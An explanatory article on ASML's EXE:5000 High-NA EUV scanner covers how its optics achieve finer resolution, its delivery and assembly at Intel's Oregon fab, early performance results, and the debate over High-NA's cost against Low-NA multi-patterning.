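# ASML's EXE:5000 at Intel: the first High-NA EUV scanner

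## How the EXE:5000 prints smaller features

The TWINSCAN EXE:5000 is a lithography scanner, a machine that uses light to print chip patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, developed it with the German optics maker Zeiss. Its optics have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55, compared with 0.33 in ASML's earlier EUV scanners, the NXE series. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and a wider cone resolves finer detail. Engineers call the new scanners High-NA and the older ones Low-NA. ASML shipped the first modules of the first EXE:5000 to the American chipmaker Intel in December 2023, after a decade of development, according to *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024).

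The EXE:5000 uses light of the same wavelength as its predecessors, 13.5 nanometres (nm), so its finer resolution comes from the wider cone of light. The wider cone also causes most of the machine's engineering problems.

### What a scanner does

A scanner works somewhat like a slide projector that shrinks the picture instead of enlarging it. Laser pulses strike droplets of tin and turn them into a plasma, which emits the EUV light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam travels in a vacuum and the scanner uses mirrors instead of lenses. A collector mirror gathers the light, a set of mirrors called the illuminator shapes it and directs it at the mask, and the projection optics carry the image from the mask to the wafer (Gräupner, Kürz and colleagues, 2021, *High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step*).

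The mask, the plate that carries the pattern, is also a mirror. According to *High-NA EUVL*, by the Belgian research institute imec, 40 to 50 alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum reflect the light, and an absorber on top, typically 60 to 70 nm thick, forms the dark parts of the pattern. The wafer is coated with a thin film of resist, a material that light makes easier or harder to dissolve. A developer liquid washes away the soluble parts, and etching then cuts the remaining pattern into the layer below.

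The scanner exposes the pattern gradually, with light falling through a narrow slit while the mask and the wafer move past it (Patel, Koch and Graphein, *ASML Dilemma*, 2023). One pass of the whole mask covers one exposure field. The stage carrying the wafer then steps to a new spot, and the scan starts again.

A chip has many layers, and the wafer returns to a scanner for each one. Each new pattern must line up with the ones beneath it, and engineers call the alignment error "overlay." Only a few layers hold the smallest features, and cheaper scanners print the others. When a feature is too fine for one exposure, chipmakers use multi-patterning, which builds a single layer from two or more exposures. The name of a manufacturing process, such as Intel's 18A, does not give the size of anything on the chip.

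### The resolution formula

A short formula, the Rayleigh equation, gives the smallest half-pitch that one exposure can print. Half-pitch means half the distance from one line to the next:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and k₁ is a number that depends on the illumination, the mask and the rest of the process. k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. Fine lines on a mask split light into separate beams, called diffraction orders, which spread further apart as the lines get finer. The optics need at least two neighbouring beams to form an image, because the interference between them produces the bright and dark stripes on the wafer. At the finest pitch that can be printed, λ / (2 × NA), the two beams just pass through opposite edges of the aperture. The half-pitch is then 0.25 × λ / NA, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.25. If the lines are any finer, the second beam falls outside the aperture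 and the stripes vanish.

With an NA of 0.33 the floor is 10.3 nm, as Bilski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *High-NA EUV imaging*, calculate. With 0.55 it is 6.1 nm. Production stays some way above the floor:

- Low-NA: λ / NA is 13.5 / 0.33 = 40.9 nm. The specified resolution of 13 nm therefore implies a k₁ of 0.318.
- High-NA: λ / NA is 13.5 / 0.55 = 24.5 nm. The specified resolution of 8 nm implies a k₁ of 0.326.

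The two values are nearly the same, about 0.32, so ASML's smaller figure of 8 nm comes from the wider aperture, not from more aggressive processing.

According to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* product page, the scanner prints features "1.7 times smaller" and allows transistor densities 2.9 times higher. The first number is the ratio of the numerical apertures, 0.55 / 0.33 = 1.67, rounded up. The second is 1.7 squared, because features shrink in both directions. The specified resolutions give slightly smaller gains, 13 / 8 = 1.63 for feature size and 2.6 for density.

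Both figures compare single exposures at each machine's resolution limit. A whole chip shrinks by less, because most of its layers never go through a High-NA scanner and Low-NA scanners with multi-patterning already print lines finer than 13 nm. The resist and the etching also limit how small features can be. In *High NA EUV lithography*, a February 2026 article, imec calls the ultimate resolution an optical promise and expects the limit for working, industry-relevant structures to lie above a 16 nm pitch (8 nm half-pitch). By 2025, imec had made metal lines with good yield at a 20 nm pitch and, with a newer etching method, at 18 nm.

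Resolution is only part of what a higher aperture buys. For features that both kinds of scanner can print, the High-NA image has steeper edges between light and dark, and ASML puts the gain in contrast at 40%. Bilski and colleagues give the relation that makes this valuable:

LCDU = k₄ × (1 / NILS) × √(hν / dose)

LCDU, local critical-dimension uniformity, is the random variation in size among features meant to be identical. NILS is the contrast measure, hν is the energy of one photon, and dose is the light energy per unit area of wafer. Each EUV photon carries so much energy that a given dose contains few of them. A dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) is about 34 photons per square nanometre. Chance differences in that number make some holes too large and others too small. A chipmaker can reduce the variation by using more light, which slows the scanner, or by increasing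 the contrast.

Before the EXE:5000 was ready, engineers measured the effect on the MET5, a small 0.5 NA exposure tool in Berkeley. *The High NA EUV exposure tool* (van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for contact holes of 16 nm half-pitch, moving from Low-NA-like to High-NA-like settings cut the variation from 4.36 to 3.15 nm and the dose from 63.0 to 57.5 mJ/cm². According to the formula, this corresponds to about 45% more contrast, close to what ASML promises for the scanner.

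### Wider cones at the mask

Because the mask is a mirror, light must arrive at a slant, or the reflected beam would overlap the incoming one. In Low-NA scanners the centre of the beam meets the mask 6 degrees off the perpendicular. The light spreads into a cone around that centre. The cone's width depends on the numerical aperture at the mask, which equals the numerical aperture at the wafer divided by the factor by which the optics shrink the image.

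Low-NA optics shrink the mask pattern four times, so the aperture at the mask is 0.33 / 4 = 0.083, and the cone of light reaches 4.7 degrees to either side of its central ray. That ray is tilted 6 degrees from the perpendicular, so light arrives at angles between 1.3 and 10.7 degrees, and the incoming and outgoing cones just avoid overlapping. With an NA of 0.55 and the same fourfold reduction, the cone would reach 7.9 degrees to either side, which is more than the tilt, so the cones would overlap.

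A steeper tilt would separate the incoming and reflected light, but at 9 degrees, the angle in Gräupner and colleagues' sketch, the outermost rays would strike the mask at about 17 degrees. The mask's reflective layers work well only within a limited range of angles, and van Schoot and colleagues mark angles of about 18 degrees as too large. The mask's absorber is also several times thicker than the wavelength, so slanting light casts shadows behind it. *High-numerical aperture extreme ultraviolet scanner for 8-nm lithography and beyond* (van Schoot, van Setten and colleagues, 2017) reports that the two effects together would make contrast unacceptably low. Its simulations showed that the optics would have to shrink the image by a factor of eight to avoid this.

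An eightfold reduction would shrink the field to a quarter of its Low-NA area. The pattern on a standard six-inch-square mask measures at most 104 × 132 mm. Dividing both sides by four gives the Low-NA field of 26 × 33 mm, while dividing them by eight gives 13 × 16.5 mm. Van Schoot and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a scanner with the smaller field would process fewer than 100 wafers an hour unless other parts improved. Larger masks would have kept the field at full size, but the industry would have had to replace the equipment that makes, inspects and handles masks.

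The beam is tilted only in the direction in which the mask scans, so a wide cone does no harm across the scan. The designers used this by giving the EXE:5000 anamorphic optics, which shrink the pattern by a factor of eight along the scan and four across it. The greater reduction narrows the cone at the mask to 3.9 degrees on either side along the scan, which also allows the tilt to drop. *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* (Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) gives a tilt of 5.4 degrees for the design. Mask makers draw the pattern at double length along the scan, and the optics restore its proportions on the wafer, where resolution is the same in both directions.

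ASML and Zeiss first considered an NA of 0.45 with a full field, but this was too close to 0.33 to be worth the effort. In 2013 they considered an NA of 0.5 with a quarter field, which was too slow. The anamorphic half field followed in 2014. *Design of an all-facet illuminator for high NA EUV lithography exposure tool* (2025) describes an NA of 0.55 as the best balance of resolution, field size and transmitted light, because optics with an NA of 0.60 would let too little light through.

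The EXE:5000 prints smaller features but exposes only a half field of 26 × 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², while a Low-NA scanner prints 858 mm² in one shot. A chip larger than the half field needs stitching, which joins two fields on the wafer, unless the industry moves to the larger masks that ASML (2026) and Intel are now preparing.

### Less depth of focus, thinner resist

A second formula governs how far the wafer's surface may stray from the plane of sharpest focus:

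DOF = k₂ × λ / NA²

DOF is the depth of focus, and k₂ is another process-dependent number. Depth of focus is inversely proportional to the square of the numerical aperture, so if k₂ stays the same, going from 0.33 to 0.55 leaves (0.33 / 0.55)² = 0.36 of the original depth. Simulations that imec cites in *High-NA EUVL* also show a loss by a factor of two to three.

The full thickness of the resist has to fit within this depth. The resist must also become thinner because a line much more than twice as tall as it is wide tends to topple, so a line 8 nm wide can be only about 16 nm high. For both reasons, imec expects films thinner than 20 nm. In its tests on a Low-NA scanner, thinner films produced lines that were rougher and harder to see in the electron microscopes chipmakers use to measure them. Levinson, in a review of High-NA lithography, also calls for better focus systems and much flatter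 wafers.

### A hole in the mirrors

The wide cone of light also complicates the projection optics, because the last mirrors before the wafer must not block one another's light. Sending the light past their edges would require steep angles of incidence, at which the mirrors reflect weakly. Zeiss instead left an opening in the middle of the last two mirrors, as in some telescopes, so that light hits the mirrors at gentler angles and more of it is reflected. Van Setten, Bottiglieri and colleagues (2019) give this higher transmission as the reason for the design in *High NA EUV lithography*.

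The opening leaves a dark patch, the central obscuration, in the middle of the cone, and diffraction orders that land on the patch never reach the wafer. For lines and spaces, Bilski and colleagues found that contrast starts to drop at a pitch of around 26 nm, where the first orders begin to touch the edge of the patch. They propose switching off the parts of the illumination that would send light there. For contact holes, however, blocking the undiffracted light sharpens the image. Aiming illumination at the patch raised contrast by about 10% in the simulations but required about 2.5% more dose.

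The mirrors must be very smooth, and Zeiss aims to control their surfaces to within 30 picometres, which is less than the radius of an atom. Gräupner and colleagues write that if a mirror were enlarged to the size of France, no bump on it would be higher than 15 micrometres. The projection optics weigh about 12 tonnes and the illuminator about 6, according to Kaumanns and colleagues.

### Speed and specifications

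Halving the field size doubles the number of exposures per wafer. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 82 full fields or 165 half fields, and the stages must speed up, scan, brake and turn for each one. ASML therefore made the stages faster. According to the full text of Middleton's article, which Nenni reposted on the trade site SemiWiki, the wafer stage accelerates at 8g, twice the rate in the NXE series, and the mask stage at 32g, four times the NXE rate. The mask stage needed the larger increase because the optics now reduce the pattern eightfold, so the mask must travel eight times as far as the wafer during a scan, up from four times.

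The number of wafers the scanner processes per hour depends on the dose. If the resist needs more light, the scanner must move more slowly unless the source is made stronger. Middleton's article gives more than 185 wafers an hour without stating a dose; 3DTested's *Intel installs industry's first commercial High-NA EUV lithography tool* gives the dose for that figure as 20 mJ/cm². The 2023 roadmap by van Schoot and colleagues gives 150, also without a dose. ASML's product page now specifies throughput at 50 mJ/cm², a more realistic dose for fine features, at which the scanner processes about 110 wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists 110 wafers an hour, or 75 with stitching, and Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports the same 110 from a 2026 ASML conference paper.

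Neither source gives the dose for the figure of 110 wafers an hour, but it can be inferred from the successor model. The EXE:5200B prints 175 wafers an hour at 50 mJ/cm², which is 60% more than the EXE:5000, according to van Gerven (2025) in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*. That works out to about 109 wafers an hour for the EXE:5000, which suggests that the 110 figure also assumes 50 mJ/cm². The high and low figures are therefore compatible, because 2.5 times the dose increases the time per wafer from about 19 seconds to 33.

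| Property | EXE:5000 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 13.5 nm | Bilski and colleagues |
| Numerical aperture | 0.55 | ASML |
| Resolution (half-pitch, one exposure) | 8 nm | ASML |
| Exposure field | 26 × 16.5 mm | Levinson |
| Overlay between two matched machines | 1.1 nm | van Schoot and colleagues |
| Weight | about 150 tonnes (Intel's figure for the EXE:5200B) | Tom's Hardware |
| Throughput at 50 mJ/cm² | about 110 wafers an hour | Tom's Hardware; dose inferred from van Gerven |

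Van Schoot and colleagues count five of the machine's eight main parts as common with the NXE series, including the light source, which sits at a different angle, the wafer stage and the wafer handler. ASML has also used High-NA parts in a Low-NA scanner. Its *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* page describes a 2024 Low-NA machine with the same bottom module as the High-NA machines, including the faster wafer stages. The projection optics and the mask stage are specific to High-NA, while the illuminator is closely based on the Low-NA one. ASML divided the scanner into four main modules, for the source, optics, mask and wafer, which its engineers can test separately before joining them.

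## Delivery, assembly and first results, 2018 to early 2025

Intel ordered the first EXE:5000 in 2018, according to Shilov's *ASML's First High-NA EUV Litho Scanner Arrives At Intel* (2023). ASML and Zeiss had turned to half-field optics four years earlier. Data Center Dynamics' *Intel receives its High-NA EUV scanner from ASML* puts the delivery seven years after the order, which would mean an order in 2016 or 2017. Intel announced its High-NA plans in 2021. In January 2022 the two companies announced a closer collaboration, and that year Intel became the first buyer of the EXE:5200, the later production model. At the time, ASML expected High-NA scanners to start supporting production in 2025.

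### From Veldhoven to Hillsboro

On 21 December 2023, ASML announced that it was shipping the first system. Reuters' *ASML ships first "High NA" lithography system to Intel* (2023) reports that the company posted a photograph of one segment leaving its headquarters in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, in a protective case tied with a red ribbon. Only part of the machine left that day. Bloomberg's *ASML Ships First Parts of New High-End Machine to Intel US Plant* (2023) cites unnamed people who said the destination was D1X, Intel's development fab in Hillsboro, Oregon. Intel announced on 4 January 2024 that major components had arrived there.

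The whole machine filled more than 250 crates, which were packed into 43 freight containers (Intel, 2024). Several cargo planes carried them to Seattle, and 20 trucks took them on to Oregon. Shilov counted only 13 containers in December, but his were truck-sized, so both counts may describe the same load. The scanner weighs more than 150 metric tons, or about 165 American short tons, the unit that Intel's photo captions appear to use.

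The assembled machine is about three storeys tall, and Intel needed a taller building for it. In 2022 the company had opened Mod 3, an extension to D1X that cost more than $3 billion and added 270,000 square feet (about 25,000 square metres) of clean room. Intel develops all its manufacturing processes in Oregon, and SemiWiki notes that each of its development fabs there is about as large as some other companies' production fabs. Intel can therefore develop a process and start production in the same buildings.

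Intel briefed reporters on 12 April 2024 and announced that month that assembly was complete and calibration had begun. The first components had arrived a little over three months earlier.

### What the machine cost

Published prices range from "more than $300 million", in Reuters' report of the shipment, to nearly $400 million, in Patel and Koch (2025), *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*. Exchange rates probably account for much of the difference. In April 2024 Reuters gave the price as about €350 million and converted it to $370 million. At the early 2024 rate of about $1.09 to the euro, €350 million is about $380 million, the figure in eeNews Europe's *ASML has started shipping second high-NA EUV litho machine*. By April 2025, when Patel and Koch were writing, the euro had risen to about $1.13, making €350 million worth about $396 million.

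The figures are consistent with a single price of around €350 million. But they come from the press and analysts and refer to the model in general, so Intel's contract price may differ. eeNews Europe puts a Low-NA scanner at about $180 million, a little under half the High-NA price.

### Two first machines

Intel's scanner was the first that ASML delivered to a customer, but another EXE:5000 was working earlier. ASML had kept that one in Veldhoven, in a laboratory it runs with imec, and the early milestones of 2024 were reached on that machine.

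In February 2024 Ann Kelleher, then Intel's head of technology development, told a conference in San Jose that the Veldhoven machine had reached "first light". The light source was already running, and light had now passed through all the mirrors to the resist on a wafer, as an ASML spokesman explained to Tom's Hardware in *Intel and ASML achieve 'First Light' milestone with world's most advanced chipmaking*. The machine had not yet printed a test pattern, and Intel's own scanner was not yet assembled.

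On 17 April 2024 ASML announced that the Veldhoven machine had printed its first patterns, closely packed lines with a half-pitch of 10 nm. Intel called them the finest lines an EUV scanner had printed. According to AnandTech's *ASML Patterns First Wafer Using High-NA EUV Tool, Ships Second High-NA Scanner* (2024), only small experimental machines had previously printed anything comparable.

A half-pitch of 10 nm is just beyond what a Low-NA scanner's optics can resolve in one exposure under any conditions, so the result was direct evidence that the wider aperture worked. It was still some way short of the specified 8 nm. A half-pitch of 10 nm corresponds to a k₁ of 0.41, and 8 nm to 0.33. ASML had completed only a coarse calibration of the optics, sensors and stages when it printed the lines, and it said its next goals were full performance and the same results "in the field".

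Published accounts give only a range of dates for the Hillsboro machine's first exposure. In mid-April 2024 ASML still had to finish integrating and calibrating the scanner, and Intel expected to begin development work later that year, according to a report Chen posted in *Intel expects High-NA stitching*. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* dates the completed integration to 2024. By February 2025 Intel was reporting a large number of exposed wafers. If it exposed them all in a single quarter, as the better evidence below suggests, it had begun by late November 2024. The first results Intel showed from its own machines were metal lines and contact holes, which were test versions of layers it could already print with Low-NA scanners.

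### Where the five machines went

ASML built five scanners of this model. In April 2024 it said it had shipped one to a second customer, which it did not name. TrendForce's *Intel Completes Assembly of Second High-NA EUV System, ASML Confirms* (2024) reported in October that Intel had installed two. The remaining customers were TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Samsung's scanner reached its Hwaseong campus by March 2025, according to van Gerven's *Samsung takes delivery of first high-NA EUV system* (2025).

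ASML (2025) told investors that it had shipped the fifth and last EXE:5000 in the first quarter of 2025 and had systems at three customers. Van Gerven lists the five as two at Intel, one each at TSMC and Samsung, and one in the joint laboratory with imec in Veldhoven. Intel's lead over its rivals was smaller than the gap between delivery dates, because all of ASML's EUV customers could use the Veldhoven machine. Van Gerven estimates that Samsung had been developing processes for about a year before its own scanner arrived.

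ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners. The Dutch government requires a licence to export them and has not let ASML ship any to China, so Chinese chipmakers could not buy an EXE:5000.

### Skipping the factory test

ASML normally builds a complete scanner of a new type in Veldhoven and tests it against the contract specifications. The machine is then taken apart and shipped to the customer's fab, where it is reassembled and tested again. For Intel's first High-NA scanner, ASML skipped the factory assembly. It tested the modules separately and shipped them to Oregon, where they were assembled into a complete scanner for the first time.

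Steven Carson, Intel's lead technologist for the High-NA scanners, described the method in February 2025 at a lithography conference held by SPIE, the international society for optics. *Turning another EUVL resolution knob* (Hogan, 2025) quotes him as saying, "We saved months in cycle time."

Carson noted that Low-NA scanners were not used in manufacturing until more than seven years after they arrived. Intel was slow to adopt them, which helped TSMC overtake it, so Intel had a reason to move faster with High-NA. A similar delay would have forced chipmakers to print their finest layers with Low-NA multi-patterning, and the new machine would have been ready too late for the processes it was meant for.

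The risk was that a fault in how the modules worked together would appear only in Oregon, far from the factory. Patel and Koch call the approach unheard of for the first unit of a new scanner technology. It seems less risky given that the Veldhoven scanner was exposing wafers while Intel's was still being assembled. ASML's engineers could find design faults there first, so the remaining risk was mostly in the individual parts sent to Hillsboro.

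In October 2024, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said High-NA scanners were less likely than other EUV machines to face delivery delays because ASML could assemble them directly at the customer's site. Maire (2024), in *SPIE Monterey*, sums up the idea as "scanner kits".

### Making masks before the scanner existed

A working scanner also needs masks, a resist and an etching process that suit it. Each normally depends on the others, so engineers develop them one after another, and many months can pass between accepting a scanner and starting a pilot line, a small production line for development. Intel tried to develop them in parallel.

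It could choose the resist early. Its engineers compared candidates on Low-NA scanners and on the MET5 exposure tool in Berkeley.

The masks were harder because a scanner does not reproduce a mask exactly. Corners come out rounded, lines print too short, and the width of a line depends on how close its neighbours are. Chipmakers compensate with optical proximity correction (OPC), software that distorts the shapes on the mask so that the printed pattern matches the design. The software relies on a model of the whole process, including how the scanner's illumination affects lines at different spacings and how much etching widens or narrows each feature.

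Engineers usually calibrate this model by printing test patterns on the actual scanner, with the final resist and etch, and fitting the model to the measurements. Intel had no High-NA scanner, so, according to Patel and Koch, it extrapolated to High-NA conditions from simulations and measurements of Low-NA exposures, and tuned the model to the result. It then used the model to design the High-NA masks.

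This shortcut is risky because a model built without wafer data tends to be inaccurate, and an inaccurate model produces masks that print the wrong shapes. Intel's best evidence that the method worked is indirect. It reported that a contact-hole layer printed with High-NA yielded about as well as the established Low-NA version, whereas early masks usually need several rounds of corrections to give a useful yield at all. The masks were ready when the scanner passed its tests, and Patel and Koch write that the wait before the pilot line could run fell to nearly zero.

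### How the scanners performed

Carson's talk, on 24 February 2025, gave the first substantial data on High-NA scanners in a chipmaker's fab. The proceedings, SPIE's *Optical and EUV Nanolithography XXXVIII* (2025), list no paper with a matching title, so the figures come from reports of the talk. Patel and Koch give the fullest account.

The power of the light source was 110% of its target. Among earlier EUV scanners, the NXE:3300, a development machine, reached 15% of its target at first shipment, and the NXE:3400B, a production machine, reached 50%. At 15% of the intended power, delivering the same dose takes almost seven times as long. Low power was a severe problem for the first Low-NA scanners, and for a time it made EUV more expensive than multi-patterning with the older deep-ultraviolet machines.

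The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NXE:3300, which had to start with an immature light source. The EXE:5000 shares its source with the NXE series, and ASML had spent years improving it by then. The percentage also cannot be converted to watts, because neither company had disclosed the source's maximum power. Still, the figure shows that the High-NA scanner avoided the main cause of its predecessor's delays.

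Reliability was 85%. Patel and Koch do not define the measure, but chipmakers generally use such figures for the share of time a machine is ready to run. Carson also said the new scanners were about twice as reliable as the earlier generation in initial testing. If both statements refer to this share, the early Low-NA machines were ready less than half the time.

Carson reported an overlay error of 0.6 nm between a layer printed on a High-NA scanner and one printed on a Low-NA scanner. ASML's engineers had specified 1.1 nm between matched machines. Good overlay between the two types is essential because a chip combines layers from both. Intel and ASML concluded from the result that stitching two half fields together carries no penalty. Patel and Koch, however, expect restrictions on what designers can place near the seam, and they doubt that every company that designs large chips will accept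 a stitched one.

Carson also said that the High-NA scanners, which have a shallow depth of focus, controlled focus better than Intel's Low-NA machines and met their specifications. The accounts of the talk give no number for focus control, so it is hard to tell how much margin remains for an uneven wafer.

These figures come from Intel, which had invested heavily in the machines. ASML, which also had an interest in their success, agreed with the figures and told investors that High-NA was far more mature than Low-NA had been at the same stage. Carson was more modest a few months later in an abstract for a June workshop, printed in EUV Litho's *2025 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2025). He wrote that the early systems had shown "acceptable introductory levels of performance" and that their usefulness would depend on how quickly they matured.

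### 30,000 wafers "in production"

The figure that attracted most attention was 30,000, the number of wafers Intel had exposed on its two machines. Accounts differ on how long this took. Patel and Koch call it a total, and *Intel, Imec report on high-NA EUV progress* (van Gerven, 2025) gives no period. Reuters, in a text reposted by hskuo in *Intel produced 30,000 wafers on ASML's high NA EUV*, reported that Intel had produced the wafers in a single quarter. ASML said the same in its prepared remarks to investors on 16 April 2025, but gave no period in a video interview about the same results (ASML, 2025).

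The figure more likely covers a single quarter, since Reuters attributes that version to Carson directly and ASML repeated it seven weeks later. The two versions may also differ little in practice. If the scanners came into regular use only in late 2024, they would have exposed most of their wafers to date within one quarter.

Even as a quarterly figure, 30,000 is small for machines of this speed. It is about 165 wafers per scanner per day, which an EXE:5000 could expose in an hour and a half at its rated 110 wafers an hour. The count may also include repeat exposures of the same wafer for different layers. The figure is good evidence that the machines ran steadily, which was Carson's point, but not that they could keep up with a production line.

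Carson also said that both scanners were "in production", but Intel was not selling chips made with them. According to Patel and Koch, the phrase meant that the scanners were running test wafers through a proven manufacturing process, probably 18A. Engineers could replace one Low-NA layer with a High-NA version, keep the rest of the process the same, and compare the results. Tom's Hardware's *Intel has processed 30,000 wafers with High-NA EUV chipmaking tool* also describes the use as research and development.

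Intel was using 18A to test the High-NA scanners, according to the corrected Reuters story by Nellis (2025), *Intel says new ASML machines are in production, with positive results*. The original version, which Reuters corrected the next day, said Intel was using the scanners to help develop 18A.

ASML's own timetable is consistent with the narrower meaning. In April 2025 Fouquet described three phases of High-NA adoption and said all customers were in the first, trying out the scanner in their research fabs. He expected them to begin running one or two layers in 2026 or 2027 to test whether the machines were ready for volume manufacturing, and to use High-NA for their most critical layers only after that.

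## Intel's plan for 18A and 14A, and the dispute over cost

Intel's hurry to adopt High-NA stems from its 10 nm process, which reached volume production several years late. The process used multi-patterning on deep-ultraviolet scanners instead of EUV, and TSMC took the lead in chipmaking during the delays. Intel concluded that it had adopted EUV too slowly and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel hedges its bet for High-NA EUV with the 14A process node* (2025), that it had made too many big bets on new techniques at once.

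These lessons conflict, since the risk of being late is a reason to buy new scanners early, and the danger of accumulating risks is a reason not to depend on them. Intel tried to follow both lessons by buying the first High-NA scanner and then twice changing its plans to depend on it less.

### From 18A to 14A

Intel originally planned to introduce High-NA in 18A, the process before 14A, but later moved 18A to Low-NA scanners. Intel said that 18A had developed faster than expected and that the new machines would not be ready in time. The timeline supports this explanation, since Intel was still calibrating its first High-NA scanner in April 2024 and 18A was already in risk production (limited early runs before volume manufacturing) a year later.

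High-NA kept a smaller role in 18A. In its April 2024 announcement, Intel promised "product proof points" on 18A in 2025, followed by production use at 14A. That phrase did not commit Intel to selling chips made with High-NA, though some observers expected Intel to do so. As late as April 2025, Clarke wrote in *TSMC shuns high-NA EUV lithography* that Intel planned to start making chips with High-NA on 18A that year. Intel had run test wafers by then, but chips for sale did not follow until 2026.

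That left 14A as the first process that would use High-NA regularly. Intel confirmed the plan at a customer event in late April 2025. At the time, it expected risk production of 14A in 2027 and volume production in 2028 (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel confirms high-NA EUV deployment for 14A node*). Intel also presented a fallback at the event. Naga Chandrasekaran, the head of technology and manufacturing at its foundry business, said Intel could make 14A's finest layers either with High-NA or with Low-NA multi-patterning.

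Both versions follow the same design rules, which are the limits a chipmaker gives its customers on things such as how narrow wires can be and how close together. Designers must work within these rules long before production starts, and a change can force them to redraw parts of a chip. With a single set of rules, Intel can choose the scanner late, or fall back on Low-NA if High-NA runs into trouble or proves too expensive, without customers having to change their designs. Chandrasekaran also said that data from 18A and 14A showed "yield parity" between the two methods, so a switch should not reduce the share of working chips on each wafer.

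Intel needed to offer this reassurance because it was trying to win customers from TSMC, and few would have wanted to risk a product on an unproven scanner. It had hedged in a similar way while developing 18A, which combined a new type of transistor with power wiring on the back of the wafer. Alongside 18A, Intel ran an internal trial process that used the new wiring with the old transistors.

The fallback means that 14A does not need High-NA. Low-NA scanners can print every feature that the shared rules allow, given enough exposures, so Intel's case for the new machines at 14A rests mainly on cost and simplicity. Under the shared rules, designers who want a design to work with either type of scanner presumably cannot use shapes that only High-NA can print, so they give up some of the resolution that Intel paid for. Intel said that High-NA offers an option to thin out the metal layers for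 better performance, but a design that relied on that option would probably be tied to the High-NA version.

Equal yield also weakens a common argument for High-NA. imec argues that multi-patterning lowers yield and adds time, cost and carbon emissions, but if Intel's two versions yield the same, multi-patterning is not causing a noticeable loss at 14A. High-NA is less mature than multi-patterning, though, so its yield may still have more room to improve.

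### One exposure in place of three

Intel's main evidence for savings is a test on a metal layer, part of the wiring that connects a chip's transistors. Carson presented the test in February 2025, along with the scanner performance figures. A single High-NA exposure replaced three Low-NA exposures in a sequence of more than 40 process steps.

Intel calls the Low-NA method self-aligned litho-etch litho-etch, or SALELE. As Patel and Koch describe it, one exposure makes the fine lines and the other two turn them into a circuit:

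1. The first exposure prints parallel lines at about twice the final pitch, which is coarse enough for a Low-NA scanner to resolve.
2. Engineers coat the lines with a very thin film and etch it so that it remains only on their sides. Each line has two sides, so when the original lines are removed, twice as many remain at half the spacing.
3. These lines run on without a break, so the second and third exposures print the cuts that divide them into separate wires. They also print the wider wires, which do not need the doubling.

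High-NA can print the lines at their final spacing, with the gaps already in place. This also removes a source of error, because wires can break or touch if the separate Low-NA exposures do not line up. Carson gave another example, reported by Hogan, in which High-NA needed two patterning layers where Low-NA needed five.

The Intel representative quoted by Tom's Hardware gave 40 as the total number of steps in the Low-NA method, though Tom's Hardware describes it as the number that High-NA eliminates. High-NA still needs many of the same steps, because the wafer must still be coated, developed and etched. IBM compared the two methods and found that SALELE takes roughly twice as many steps as a single High-NA exposure. At that ratio, High-NA eliminated about 20 of the 40 steps in Intel's test. Another Tom's Hardware article, *Intel has championed High-NA EUV chipmaking tools* (2025), puts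 the Low-NA total at about 30.

The saving was probably smaller in the layer where High-NA had matched the Low-NA yield. That layer contains the contact holes, small openings that chipmakers fill with metal to connect one layer to the next. Patel and Koch assume that its Low-NA version used only two exposures, each with its own etch.

At the April event, an Intel representative summed up the reason for using High-NA as "It's lower cost." Carson's talk had not addressed cost. Patel and Koch point out that Intel was running the two methods side by side and must have known which was cheaper.

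### The price of an exposure

The public dispute over cost began before Intel had its machine. On 11 December 2023, ten days before ASML announced the first shipment, Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis published a cost model in which High-NA was more expensive than Low-NA double patterning at every process generation until about 2030.

Patel and colleagues base their argument on dose, which rises steeply as features get finer and so slows the scanner. In double patterning, each exposure prints features about twice the final size, so the dose is low and the scanner can run as fast as its stages allow. In their model, two quick passes therefore cost less than one slow pass on a High-NA machine, which is nearly twice the price. High-NA remains more expensive even with a 1-kilowatt light source, and the faster stages that ASML developed for it also help Low-NA scanners. Patel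 and colleagues also noticed that ASML's presentations promised a lower cost than double patterning in 2020, but only a simpler process from 2021.

In their model, the gap closes at the 1 nm generation, when they expect chipmakers to start stacking transistors. Features would then stop shrinking, so the required dose would stop rising while resists and light sources kept improving.

Mark Phillips, Intel's director of lithography hardware, disagreed in an interview with Tom's Hardware. He said High-NA is cost-effective "if you use it for the things that it was designed to do" and if the chipmaker trusts the machine's schedule enough to plan the process around it. *High-NA EUV lithography is more cost-effective than low-NA EUV double patterning*, a forum post that reproduces press coverage of the exchange, quotes these conditions.

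Luciana Meli, who manages lithography research at IBM, gave better numbers in February 2025. Patel and Koch report her estimates, which draw on simulations and on IBM's work at the High-NA laboratory in Veldhoven. She estimated that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as one Low-NA exposure, but that a SALELE process with four masks costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as a single High-NA pass.

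The first of these figures gives a simple break-even. If one Low-NA exposure costs 1 unit, the exposures alone compare as follows:

| Low-NA exposures replaced | Low-NA cost | High-NA cost | Effect of switching to High-NA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 150% dearer |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 25% dearer |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 17% cheaper |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 38% cheaper |

High-NA therefore saves money when it replaces three exposures, as in Intel's metal layer, but not when it replaces two, as it probably did in the contact layer. van Gerven (2025) reports the same threshold in *Semianalysis upholds its high-NA EUV cost-effectiveness analysis*. The later Tom's Hardware article says High-NA is 2.5 times more expensive when it replaces two passes, but that figure compares single exposures.

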